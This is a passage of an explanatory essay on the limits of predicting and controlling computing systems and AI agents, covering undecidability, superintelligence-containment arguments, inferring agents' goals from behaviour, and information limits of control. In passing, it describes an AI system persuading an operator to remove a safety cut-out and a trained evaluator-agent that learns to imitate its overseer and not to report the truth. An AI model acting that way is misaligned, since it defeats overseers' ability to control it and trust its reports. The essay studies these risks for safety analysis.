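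But Antihydra's whole future follows from the number 8 rather than from chance, and nobody has proved that the odd and even numbers stay balanced. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, October 2026) still described its halting as unknown. The team's AI system, which uses Google's Gemini models, found exact arithmetic rules for eleven other six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, and proved the rules correct. Nobody knows whether any of those eleven halts either. Lovelace's observation that people can know a machine's procedure completely without knowing the answer applies to all twelve.

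Somebody may still prove whether Antihydra halts. In 1972 John Conway proved that a broad class of similar arithmetic rules is undecidable, but that doesn't rule out a proof about a single machine. People have built a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is false. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the hypothesis, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports. This machine therefore never halts. The proof runs to 17 million lines and gives no general method for other machines.

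Some individual machines do raise a deeper difficulty. Blanchard and colleagues describe one with 748 states that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody can prove that it does from ZF alone. A mathematician could prove it from stronger axioms, but would then have to trust those axioms.

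### Undecidable motion and undecidable control

Moving objects can also compute. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a particle moving through a three-dimensional field of forces can imitate a Turing machine. The particle's position stores the tape. The symbols to the right of the head are the binary digits of one coordinate, and those to the left are the digits of another. When the head moves one cell to the right, a digit passes from the first coordinate to the second. This amounts to doubling the first (and dropping the whole-number part) and halving the second, which forces can do by stretching and squeezing the particle's path in the right way.

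Whether such a particle ever enters a particular region can depend on whether a program halts. No procedure can answer this for every starting position, even if the forecaster knows the position exactly, so this obstacle is different from chaos. It is also much more fragile, because an error of one part in a thousand scrambles every symbol after about the tenth, and real particles are subject to a good deal of noise. Moore's result applies to idealised motion and gives no reason to expect a robot vacuum cleaner's behaviour to be uncomputable.

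In 1999, the control theorists Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis studied hybrid systems, which combine continuously changing quantities with switches between rules. A room whose thermostat turns the heater on and off is one example. One class they considered has two linear rules, one for each side of a dividing plane. They asked whether a system is stable, meaning that it settles down, and whether it is controllable, meaning that some sequence of inputs will bring it to a desired state. For the simple classes they studied, they proved that such basic questions are either undecidable or NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast.

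An engineer can still prove that a particular thermostat works. But asking whether systems can be controlled, instead of whether their behavior can be predicted, doesn't avoid the limits on prediction, because Blondel and Tsitsiklis showed that there is no general test for controllability either.

### Are there shortcuts?

Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a century without working through every day in between. In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut, so predicting what they will do takes as much work as running them. He called this computational irreducibility, and his main examples were simple rules such as Rule 110.

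The robot that contradicts its own predictor shows that no shortcut works for every system. It is much harder to show that a particular system has no shortcut, because that requires ruling out every method anyone might devise. Busy beaver researchers keep finding shortcuts that are far from obvious. No computer could run all the steps of the record six-state machine, but researchers know it halts because they found rules that skip almost all of them. Antihydra also has rules that shorten its work. One early application replaces 250 steps of the original machine, and later ones replace far more, but researchers still haven't shown whether Antihydra halts.

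Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied to Wolfram in 2004 that people seldom want every detail. They grouped the cells of simple automata into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a new rule that these cells would follow. A rule worked if running the original automaton for several steps and then summarising it gave the same result as summarising it first and running the new rule. They found such rules for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including at least one universal automaton. Some of the new rules were much easier to predict than the originals.

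A summary may leave out what the forecaster cares about, so this doesn't make irreducible systems predictable in general. It does mean that a system with undecidable behaviour can still have firm limits on what it does. In Rule 110, for example, the pattern 01010 can never appear after the starting row. If its cells are numbered 1 to 5, cell 3 can become 0 only if, one step earlier, cells 3 and 4 were both 0 or cells 2, 3 and 4 were all 1.

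If cells 3 and 4 were both 0, cell 5 must have been 1, since otherwise cell 4 would have stayed 0. But a 1 with a 0 on its left stays 1, and cell 5 became 0. If cells 2, 3 and 4 were all 1, cell 1 must have been 0, since otherwise cell 2 would have become 0. But a 0 with a 1 on its right becomes 1, and cell 1 became 0. Both possibilities fail, so no row can produce the pattern. This short proof establishes a bound prediction about a machine that can run any program.

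### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting argument to an AI far more capable than any human. They imagine a program that runs an arbitrary program T and, if T finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people. This program causes harm if and only if T halts. Since no procedure can tell for every program and input whether the program will halt, none can tell for every program and input whether running it will be harmful. They define containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise, and conclude that containment is incomputable. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, with the state of the world as the program's input.

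The harm theorem is correct, but the title claims much more. The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it leaves open whether someone could prove a particular superintelligence harmless. It also doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones. How many useful programs it would block is a serious practical question that we can't answer using the halting problem.

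Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that we might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. They state the theorem as though it covered every non-trivial property of a Turing machine. That can't be right, because "has fewer than six states" is a non-trivial property that anyone can check by counting. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concludes that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether we can decide if a machine is intelligent, contained or moral. But Fox stresses that certainty about any of these would require a formal proof, which is a very high standard.

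### Building programs whose behaviour people can prove

*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, an essay that raises the concern that prediction may be impossible for advanced AI, also presents the main reply to the halting argument. The same argument shows that no general method can tell whether a program will behave like a calculator, yet people build reliable calculators. The essay responds that AI developers then bear the burden of proof and would have to show at least that their system will never run arbitrary programs in the course of its work.

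Controlling a system doesn't always require predicting everything its program will do. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the thermostat's two rules with a computer that can run any program, and adds a separate cut-out that breaks the heater's circuit whenever the sensor reads above 20.5 °C. It may be impossible to predict when the new controller will call for heat. But as long as the cut-out works and the computer can't interfere with it, the heater won't run when the sensor reads above 20.5 °C, whatever program the computer runs. An engineer can prove this from the wiring without reading the program.

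Designers can also keep the whole program simple enough to check. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but it accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe can be verified and is fully controllable. The game has only a few thousand possible positions, so a verifier can check them all. Larger systems need proofs that cover many cases at once. For example, the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, rely on safety software that its developers proved correct against a written specification.

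Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge such successes and themselves mention train scheduling, but they think the necessary restrictions would make a superintelligence useless. A system meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need flexible programs and a lot of information about the world. This is a better argument than their theorem. A cut-out can enforce a temperature limit because a cheap sensor can measure temperature, but no sensor measures harm to humanity.

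The same difficulty affects ordinary systems that learn from data. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until a neural network performs well, without arranging them to make proofs about the network easy. A single pass through an ordinary network with a fixed number of layers takes a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem is not the obstacle. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of small networks, with 300 artificial neurons each, that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. They also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete for the common type of network they studied, so no known method is fast for every large network of that type.

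Even with unlimited computing power, people would still have to decide what to prove. A requirement such as "the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left" can be stated precisely in terms of numbers. But nobody has a mathematical definition of the images that show a pedestrian, so "the network recognises every pedestrian" can't be stated that way. Fox makes the same point about human wishes in general, because people would have to state them precisely enough for a machine to interpret them faithfully.

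The halting problem applies in full again when a trained system writes and runs its own code, because no general method can tell what arbitrary code will eventually do. Its developers can still limit what that code can reach, as the cut-out limits the heater, and can prove that the limit holds for any code the system writes. The proof covers only the software and hardware that the developers modelled, so the limit could still fail because of a flaw outside the model or because the system persuades an operator to remove it.

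## How much can be predicted from an agent's goals and its past behaviour?

People routinely predict what someone will do from what that person wants or has done before, without knowing how a brain works. This can also work for an agent (a goal-directed autonomous system), even if nobody can analyse its program. An agent's goal mainly helps to predict outcomes. Its past behaviour can help to predict actions too, but much less once its surroundings change.

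### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have beaten him themselves, and they could not reliably predict its next move. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But the programmers knew that it would try to win. A weak player facing it could have been nearly certain of losing, with little idea of how the game would go.

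The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write a story about a person with artificially amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that nobody could. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes it as being less sure of a capable program's exact actions but surer of their outcome.

Arbital's article uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that forecasts of individual moves don't capture a spectator's expectations about who will win. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down how likely each legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A move that looked unlikely is probably a blunder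 if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the spectator has probably missed a reason for it.

In the simplest case, the spectator knows nothing about chess and gives each of the 20 possible opening moves a probability of 5%. Those probabilities accurately reflect what the spectator knows, but a program that used them to choose its moves would play at random and lose even to a beginner.

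Deep Blue's victory is predictable because the program adjusts to whatever its opponent does, as a thermostat adjusts to the weather. The forecaster still has to know what the goal is and that the program is good enough to reach it. Even then, the goal determines only part of the outcome. The other details, such as which pieces are left on the board, are unimportant when Deep Blue wins, but they matter for a household robot that could break things on its way to the kitchen.

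Bound predictions can fill some of this gap. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice who can't imagine a chess program's strategies still knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice can predict this because the program has no arm, whatever its goal is.

### Would a perfect predictor have to be as intelligent as the agent?

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess example into a general proof. He defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and supposes that some person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.

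If the argument works, it shows only that a person can't predict *every* decision, and they might still predict nearly all of them. Yampolskiy writes that nobody can predict specific actions "precisely and consistently", and he accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. A stronger point in his favour is that someone who foresaw 95 of every 100 of Deep Blue's moves would probably miss the ones that decided the game, because a weaker player would not have thought of them.

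The inference that someone who makes the same decisions as an agent is equally smart also ignores time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. A person working through its program by hand, at one position a second, would need more than a thousand years to predict a move that took Deep Blue three minutes. The prediction would be correct, but the person would be no better at chess. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by saying only that the programmers give up predicting exact moves "without machine aid". With a faster computer, they could compute each move of a deterministic program before it was played.

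Slow prediction comes too late during the game, as Wiener worried, but it can be useful before anyone switches a system on. Engineers can run a copy on test cases and take as long as they like to study the results, though they will only learn about the cases they think to test.

Yampolskiy also suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be from the difference in intelligence between the agent and its predictor. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because it plays far worse than Deep Blue but its moves are just as hard to guess. His conclusion that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible doesn't follow from the proof either. He agrees that people can often predict outcomes, and quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that the laws of physics exclude some possibilities whatever an AI's goals are. To show that no AI could be completely safe, he would need to show that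 every useful bound on outcomes can fail.

### Inferring what an agent will do from what it has done

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they wrote it. The developers of a trained system know what they rewarded, but they have to infer from its behaviour what it learned to pursue and what it learned about the world.

Inferring an agent's goal from its past behaviour can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change, as with Braitenberg's vehicles under a brighter bulb. Someone who watches a thermostat for years might conclude that it tries to keep the room at 20 °C. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room cools, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it on. An observer who expected the thermostat to find another way to reach 20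 °C would be wrong, because it has no model of what its switch does and can't adapt when the switch does something else.

More capable agents may contain such a model, but an observer has to work out which one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies what an observer can predict in that case. The agent in the paper acts on an internal causal model, a set of rules for how each quantity depends on others and on hidden factors. It chooses the decision with the best expected outcome under that model. The model is only a mathematical description that fits the agent's choices. The observer sees the choices, the circumstances and the results, but not the model.

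Bellot and colleagues make two strong assumptions. They assume that the agent is competent, meaning that its model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the setting where the observer watched it. They also assume that the agent always chooses the decision its model rates highest.

After the setting changes, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision because, under every internal model that fits the observations, some other decision scores higher. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two options, the two are equivalent. Weak predictability is a bound prediction about a single choice, and it may be enough for a safety engineer if it rules out the dangerous decision.

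### What the observer can rule out

Their first theorem covers a change that fixes a variable Z at a value z. Let Y be the result the agent tries to maximise, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each decision a, let p(a) be the share of observed cases in which Z already had the value z, and let m(a) be the average result in those cases.

Fixing Z at z changes nothing in the cases where it had that value anyway, so there the agent's model must agree with the record. In the remaining cases, the observer has no evidence about what the agent expects. It might expect complete failure or complete success. After the change, the agent's expected result for decision a could therefore be anything from

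p(a) m(a)

to

p(a) m(a) + 1 − p(a)

The observer can rule out decision b if and only if the lowest possible figure for some other decision a is above the highest possible figure for b:

p(a) m(a) − [p(b) m(b) + 1 − p(b)] > 0

If the agent also learns some circumstances c before deciding, such as a patient's age, the condition becomes

q(a) m(a) / [q(a) + 1 − p(a)] − [q(b) m(b) + 1 − p(b)] / [q(b) + 1 − p(b)] > 0

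where q(a) is the share of cases with both c and z, and m(a) is now the average result in those cases. Whenever the condition fails for every pair of decisions, Bellot and colleagues can construct two internal models that fit all the observations and favour different decisions.

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose the agent learns none of the circumstances beforehand, and Z had the value z in the same share p of cases for both decisions. Then the difference between the average results, m(a) − m(b), has to be larger than (1 − p)/p. This threshold is about 11 percentage points if p is 90%, and about 67 points if p is 60%. If p is 50% or less, no record could let the observer rule anything out.

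### Two models of the same patients

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure, which has two levels, also affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and nobody can observe a patient's type.

The AI is then deployed to patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. The table gives the original results and the predictions of two possible internal models, A and B, for the new patients.

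| Patient type | Original blood pressure | Recovers originally with 0 / with 1 | Model A, pressure fixed: 0 / 1 | Model B, pressure fixed: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | level 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | level 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | level 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | level 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | level 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
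| Share recovering | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the original results exactly, so an observer can't tell which one the AI has by watching it work. They also agree about patients of types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already at level 1. They differ on the other three types because the AI never observed those patients at level 1.

Most observers would probably expect the AI to choose treatment 1 after the change, because treatment 1 originally cured 60% of patients and treatment 0 cured 40%. Among patients with blood pressure at level 1, treatment 1 cured all and treatment 0 cured half. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, expecting it to cure 80% of patients and treatment 0 to cure 20%. But an AI with model B would choose treatment 0, because it would expect a recovery rate of 80% with that treatment and only 40% with treatment 1.

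Here p is 0.4 for both treatments, while m is 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 0. By the theorem, the expected recovery rate is between 0.4 and 1 for treatment 1, and between 0.2 and 0.8 for treatment 0. The advantage that the AI sees in treatment 1 could therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8, and model B gives the lowest value. The observer can't rule out either treatment, and since p is below half, no other pattern of recoveries would have changed that.

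This is a worst-case result. It treats every compatible model equally, however far-fetched, and Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of probabilities in their bounds may be a limitation. "Not predictable" here means that nobody can prove what the AI will do. An observer with good reason to think model A much more likely could still make a sensible guess.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Real agents are not perfectly competent, and they may pursue something slightly different from what their developers measured. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions and for other changes in setting. The observer can rule out a treatment only if another treatment's smallest possible advantage over it is above zero.

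| Situation | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 1 | Smallest possible advantage of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions, blood pressure fixed | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| AI's probabilities slightly wrong (total variation distance up to 0.1) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| AI pursues its own notion of health, present in at least 90% of measured recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Relation between the AI's goal and measured recovery unknown | −1 | −1 |
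| Older patients, 90% with blood pressure at level 1 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

A figure of −1 means that the record gives no information. The analysis also covers an agent that only approximately maximises its expected result, and so may not respond to small differences. The observer then has to show that one decision beats another by more than some margin.

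The range narrows if the observer knows something about which variables share hidden causes, because fewer internal models then fit. Observations from several settings narrow it even more. In the medical example, watching the AI treat patients who already take the blood pressure drug would settle the question, but the observer would then hardly be predicting behaviour in an unfamiliar setting.

Some of an agent's expectations do not show in its behaviour. One of the theorems concerns fairness, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well in another group. If 60% of one group's patients recover, the agent's model could imply that belonging to the other group would have raised that rate by 40 points, lowered it by 60, or made no difference. Observing the agent's behaviour for longer would not narrow down these possibilities.

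The framework leaves out feedback loops, and Bellot and colleagues warn that the bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters. This is a serious gap for simple autonomous systems, many of which rely on feedback. However, the theorems do not rule out predicting the outcomes that feedback maintains.

### Testing an agent instead of watching it

An observer who can set tests learns much more than one who can only watch. Levine describes a method that Richens and Everitt published in 2024. Suppose one treatment works only for patients with a hidden condition, and another works only for patients without it. The experimenter varies how common the condition is and tells the agent the percentage. As the condition becomes more common, the agent at some point switches to the first treatment. If it switches at 40%, then 0.4 times the cure rate it expects from the first treatment must equal 0.6 times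 the rate it expects from the second, so it must expect the rates to be in the ratio 3 to 2.

Richens and Everitt proved that a tester who runs enough tests of this kind can recover an approximate causal model from almost any agent that responds well to every local change in its surroundings. The tester has to know the agent's goal, and the proof assumes unlimited, exact queries. According to Levine, how many experiments a real tester would need is an open problem.

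Tests can vary the goal instead of the surroundings. In Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), *General agents contain world models*, the tester gives an agent a choice between two long tasks and sees which one it attempts, which reveals which it treats as more achievable. From such choices, an algorithm works out the probability P that a given action leads to a given state, with an error of at most

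√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where n is the number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible success rate. An agent that manages 101-step goals half as often as the best possible agent still reveals a 50% probability to within 10 points. An agent that pursues only immediate results reveals nothing.

The algorithm also worked in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The proof applies only to agents that can see the full state of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) aims to remove this restriction.

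These results don't contradict the medical example, because they address a different question. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can handle every new goal in a familiar world without its behaviour revealing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. An observer needs to know which variable causes the other when something fixes one of them. A tester therefore has to change the agent's surroundings to predict how it will respond to such changes.

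### Uncertainty about the goal

This is harder if the goal is also unknown. If a robot turns left at every junction, its goal may be to reach a charger that its model places on the left, or to avoid one that its model places on the right. Levine notes that nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations of the two fit the behaviour equally well.

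Two different goals can also produce the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine training an agent to judge whether computer code is correct, using accurate labels from a human engineer. The agent might learn to report whether the code works, or to report what the engineer would say. Its answers are the same either way until it is given code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that if training selects only for good performance, and the evaluator would make mistakes outside the training cases, training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

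Friedl and colleagues, who include Richens and Everitt, also say that the earlier paper's analysis of imperfectly learned goals covers only goals that remain correlated with the intended one when the setting changes. This seems to understate what the medical example covers, because its calculation uses the correlation only in the original setting and allows for any relation elsewhere. But the resulting bounds are too wide to rule out either treatment, so the practical difference is small.

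An agent's goals can be easy to infer when nothing changes. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), neural networks used records of simulated agents' actions to identify their goals with 98–100% accuracy. The networks identified the agents' belief systems, meaning how the agents interpreted their objectives, with at most 34% accuracy.

### Asking the agent

Bellot and colleagues leave out what an AI system writes about its own expectations, because the system may not act on them. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how closely stated expectations match actions in language models, which are AI systems trained on text. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Each model answered 16 questions about every case, some asking for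 a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to take a bet at given odds.

Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to estimate a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The method still worked well when they fitted it in two fields and applied it to the third. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers.

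Weaker models were much harder to predict, which is the opposite of what Yampolskiy's rule of thumb suggests. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, since Smolin and Wilder's forecasts relied on the model's other answers about the same case. Their study also doesn't contradict Bellot and colleagues, because it varied the question and the subject but never changed how the world worked in a way that would distinguish model A from model B.

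### Looking inside

Someone who could read the medical AI's internal model would only have to look up what it predicts for a type 5 patient with blood pressure at level 1. For a thermostat, the equivalent is opening the case and following the wires. Trained neural networks are harder to read, but there is some evidence that looking inside them helps with prediction. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to predict whether a language model will answer correctly in unfamiliar conditions. Internal features that helped to cause the answers were better predictors than features chosen without regard to their causal role. However, knowing that an answer will be wrong is not enough to predict what the model will do instead.

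Internal evidence could also help explain failures. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies an agent's model only for the parts of its environment where the agent performs well, because poor performance elsewhere might come from a bad model or from bad planning. Behaviour alone may not show which is the cause. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore assesses agents' actions against their internal beliefs as well as the facts.

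Researchers often read a network by training a small additional program, called a probe, to translate the network's internal activity into statements about the world. Richens and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether the knowledge was in the agent or in the probe. They add that a probe may need retraining if the agent or its environment changes, which is when a forecaster most needs it to work.

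## Can a system be controlled without being predicted?

Someone who keeps watching the bouncing robot can correct a forecast of its position before the error grows large. Control theorists have worked out how many bits of observation per second are needed to control an unstable system. A controller that receives enough bits can hold some systems in place without predicting what they will do next.

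### One bit per step

Take a system that follows the rule

x' = 2x + u

where x is its distance from where we want it, u is a push that the controller chooses, and x' is the distance one step later. Without a push, any error doubles at each step.

Suppose the controller knows only that x starts somewhere between −1 and 1, and must choose every push in advance. Trajectories from two possible starting points receive the same pushes, so the gap between them doubles at each step under any plan. If they start a thousandth apart, they are more than 1 apart after ten steps and more than 1,000 apart after twenty. No plan can keep both near zero for long, and halving the initial uncertainty delays the divergence by only one step.

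Now add a sensor that reports one bit per step, namely whether x is positive or negative. The controller pushes by −1 if x is positive and by +1 if it is negative. If x is between 0 and 1, doubling it gives a number between 0 and 2, and the push brings that back to between −1 and 1. The same holds for negative x, so x stays in range forever. For example, x goes from 0.3 to −0.4, 0.2, −0.6, −0.2 and 0.6.

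Fewer than one bit per step would not be enough. With b bits per step, the controller can receive at most 2^(bn) message sequences in n steps, so it can follow at most that many plans. Each plan works only for starting points within an interval of width 2/2ⁿ, because the gaps between them double n times. The starting range has width 2, so covering it takes at least 2ⁿ plans, and b must therefore be at least 1.

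The controller succeeds even though nobody can predict its pushes. If the range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the sensor's readings amount to the binary digits of the starting position, so predicting the twentieth push requires knowing that position to about one part in a million. If all starting positions are equally likely, someone who has seen every earlier reading still has only a 50% chance of guessing the next push. But they can be certain that x will always stay between −1 and 1.

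### Adding disturbances

One bit is only just enough in this example. If a disturbance can also move x by up to 1 centimetre at each step, the range in which x might lie widens by a centimetre on each side every time, and the controller eventually loses control of x.

In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (2018), Kostina, Peres and colleagues proved how many different messages a controller needs per step when there are disturbances. If errors grow by a factor a at each step, the minimum is the whole-number part of a, plus one. A system whose errors double needs three messages, such as "left", "middle" and "right". If the growth factor is at least 1 but less than 2, two messages, or one bit, are enough.

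With one bit and disturbances no larger than B, the controller can keep the system within a distance of

B / (1 − a/2)

For disturbances of 1 centimetre, this is 4 centimetres if a is 1.5, 20 centimetres if a is 1.9, and 2 metres if a is 1.99.

This simple scheme would fail after a rare, much larger disturbance, because the usual pushes could not bring the system back from so far away. Kostina and colleagues' controller therefore occasionally uses a bit to check whether x is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops pushing and tests larger and larger ranges until it finds one that contains x. The average error stays bounded, though a single excursion can be arbitrarily large.

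### The data-rate theorem

Most systems have more than one variable. A linear system (one whose next state is a weighted sum of its present variables and the pushes) stretches errors in some directions and shrinks them in others. The data-rate theorem states that controlling such a system requires an information rate R, in bits per step, of

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

where the λᵢ are the growth factors, and the sum covers only those larger than 1 in size. If errors double in one direction, grow by half in a second and shrink by half in a third, the threshold is 1 + 0.58 + 0, or about 1.6 bits per step. When growth is measured continuously, as with the Lyapunov exponent, dividing the exponent by 0.693 converts it into bits.

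The classical theorem assumes that a perfect sensor sends its readings over a limited link. In *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that the same minimum applies when the sensor is the bottleneck. If its readings carry less information than this minimum, later processing cannot make up for it. Meeting the minimum may not be enough, since sensors that leave an awkwardly shaped uncertainty can require a higher rate. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, a noisy link must also meet a stricter standard than ordinary reliable communication to keep an unstable system under control.

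As an illustration only, we can apply the threshold to the growth rates that Nehmzow and Walker estimated for their robot. Wall following, at 0.1 per second, gives a threshold of 0.14 bits per second, or one yes-or-no answer every seven seconds. Bouncing, at 0.3 per second, gives 0.43 bits per second, or one answer every 2.3 seconds. Both rates are low, even though nobody can forecast the robot's position more than about a minute ahead.

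However, the estimated growth rates probably include noise, and a robot is not a linear system. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (2026) warns that putting growth rates measured on a non-linear machine into this formula does not automatically give its true threshold. The machine may not even have a single threshold. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that one formula covers holding a linear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and bringing it back from anywhere, but that these are fundamentally different problems for a non-linear system.

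The required rate can also be lower than the formula gives. In *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, Kawan (2020) proved that, for a class of chaotic systems, keeping the system inside a region requires information at a rate of at least the total instability minus the part that never drives the system out of the region. If the region contains an attractor that holds the system there, the controller needs no information. Similarly, the bouncing robot stays in its arena without any observation because the walls confine it, but keeping it near a chosen spot would require continual observations.

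### What a bit of observation can achieve

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit that also covers non-linear systems. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin that nobody has looked at and 0 for a coin that certainly shows heads. Their theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I

where ΔH_closed is the entropy that a controller removes with feedback, ΔH_open is the most it could remove without looking, and I is the information that its observation gives about the system's state. Each bit of observation therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

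In their example, a system is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. The controller can either leave the state alone or flip it, and the goal is state 0. Acting without measuring the state leaves it just as uncertain, so it removes no entropy. If the controller measures the state first, it gains one bit of information, flips the state only if it is 1, and always ends with 0, which removes exactly one bit of entropy.

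*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, their longer paper of 2004, repeats the example with a faulty sensor. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits. The final state is then wrong 10% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the controller has again removed as much as it learned. The paper also gives a simple proof of the theorem. After each reading, a feedback controller is in the same position as a blind controller that faces fewer possibilities. The reading removes I bits on average, and blind action can remove at most ΔH_open from what is left. (The 2004 version defines ΔH_open as the best that blind action could achieve from any starting distribution, because the reading changes the distribution.)

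If the controller also had an action that set the state to 0 whatever it was before, it would not need to observe the state. Touchette and Lloyd compare this kind of control to a handbrake. Some systems can therefore be controlled without prediction or observation, if an action brings every starting state to the same final state.

A system can have low entropy without being controlled, though. A sensor that is always wrong still supplies a full bit of information, because a controller designed for the fault can reverse every reading. A controller that uses the readings uncorrected would set the state to 1 every time. The state would then have zero entropy and so be perfectly predictable, but it would be the opposite of the intended one. This is another counterexample to the claim that prediction is sufficient for control.

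Repeated observations are worth less if they overlap. For example, a second thermometer next to the first adds very little information. Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that over a series of control steps, only information that earlier steps have not supplied lowers the entropy further.

### Steering chaos with small nudges

In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published a method of controlling chaotic systems with very small adjustments. Touchette and Lloyd tested their theorem on this method, using a standard example of chaos called the logistic map:

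x' = r x(1 − x)

With r set to 3.7825, x jumps about between 0 and 1 without settling. There is one value, about 0.7356, at which x would stay put, but it is unstable because any small deviation from it changes sign and grows by a factor of about 1.78 at each step.

The controller does nothing until x happens to land between 0.725 and 0.745. It then changes r by seven times the distance between x and the target, a change of less than 2%. Near the target, an error that would have grown by a factor of 1.78 each step instead shrinks to about 0.42 of its size, so an error of 0.01 becomes about 0.004 after one step and 0.002 after two. In the simulation that Touchette and Lloyd plotted, they switched the control on at step 50, and x stayed close to the target until they switched it off at step 150, when the chaos immediately returned.

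The controller can't predict when x will first come within reach, but it doesn't have to, because a chaotic path normally passes close to the target eventually. It only needs to predict how a small change in r will affect the next value of x.

The theorem limits how precise this control can be. The Lyapunov exponent for this value of r is 0.41 per step, so uncertainty grows by an average factor of about 1.5 per step. To hold x within an interval, the controller therefore has to measure x with a resolution at least 1.5 times finer than that interval. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 paths for each of four targets, and the controllers came close to the limit but did not exceed it. The small shortfall probably comes partly from their use of an average growth rate, since errors at the target grow by a factor of 1.78.

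### The price of precision

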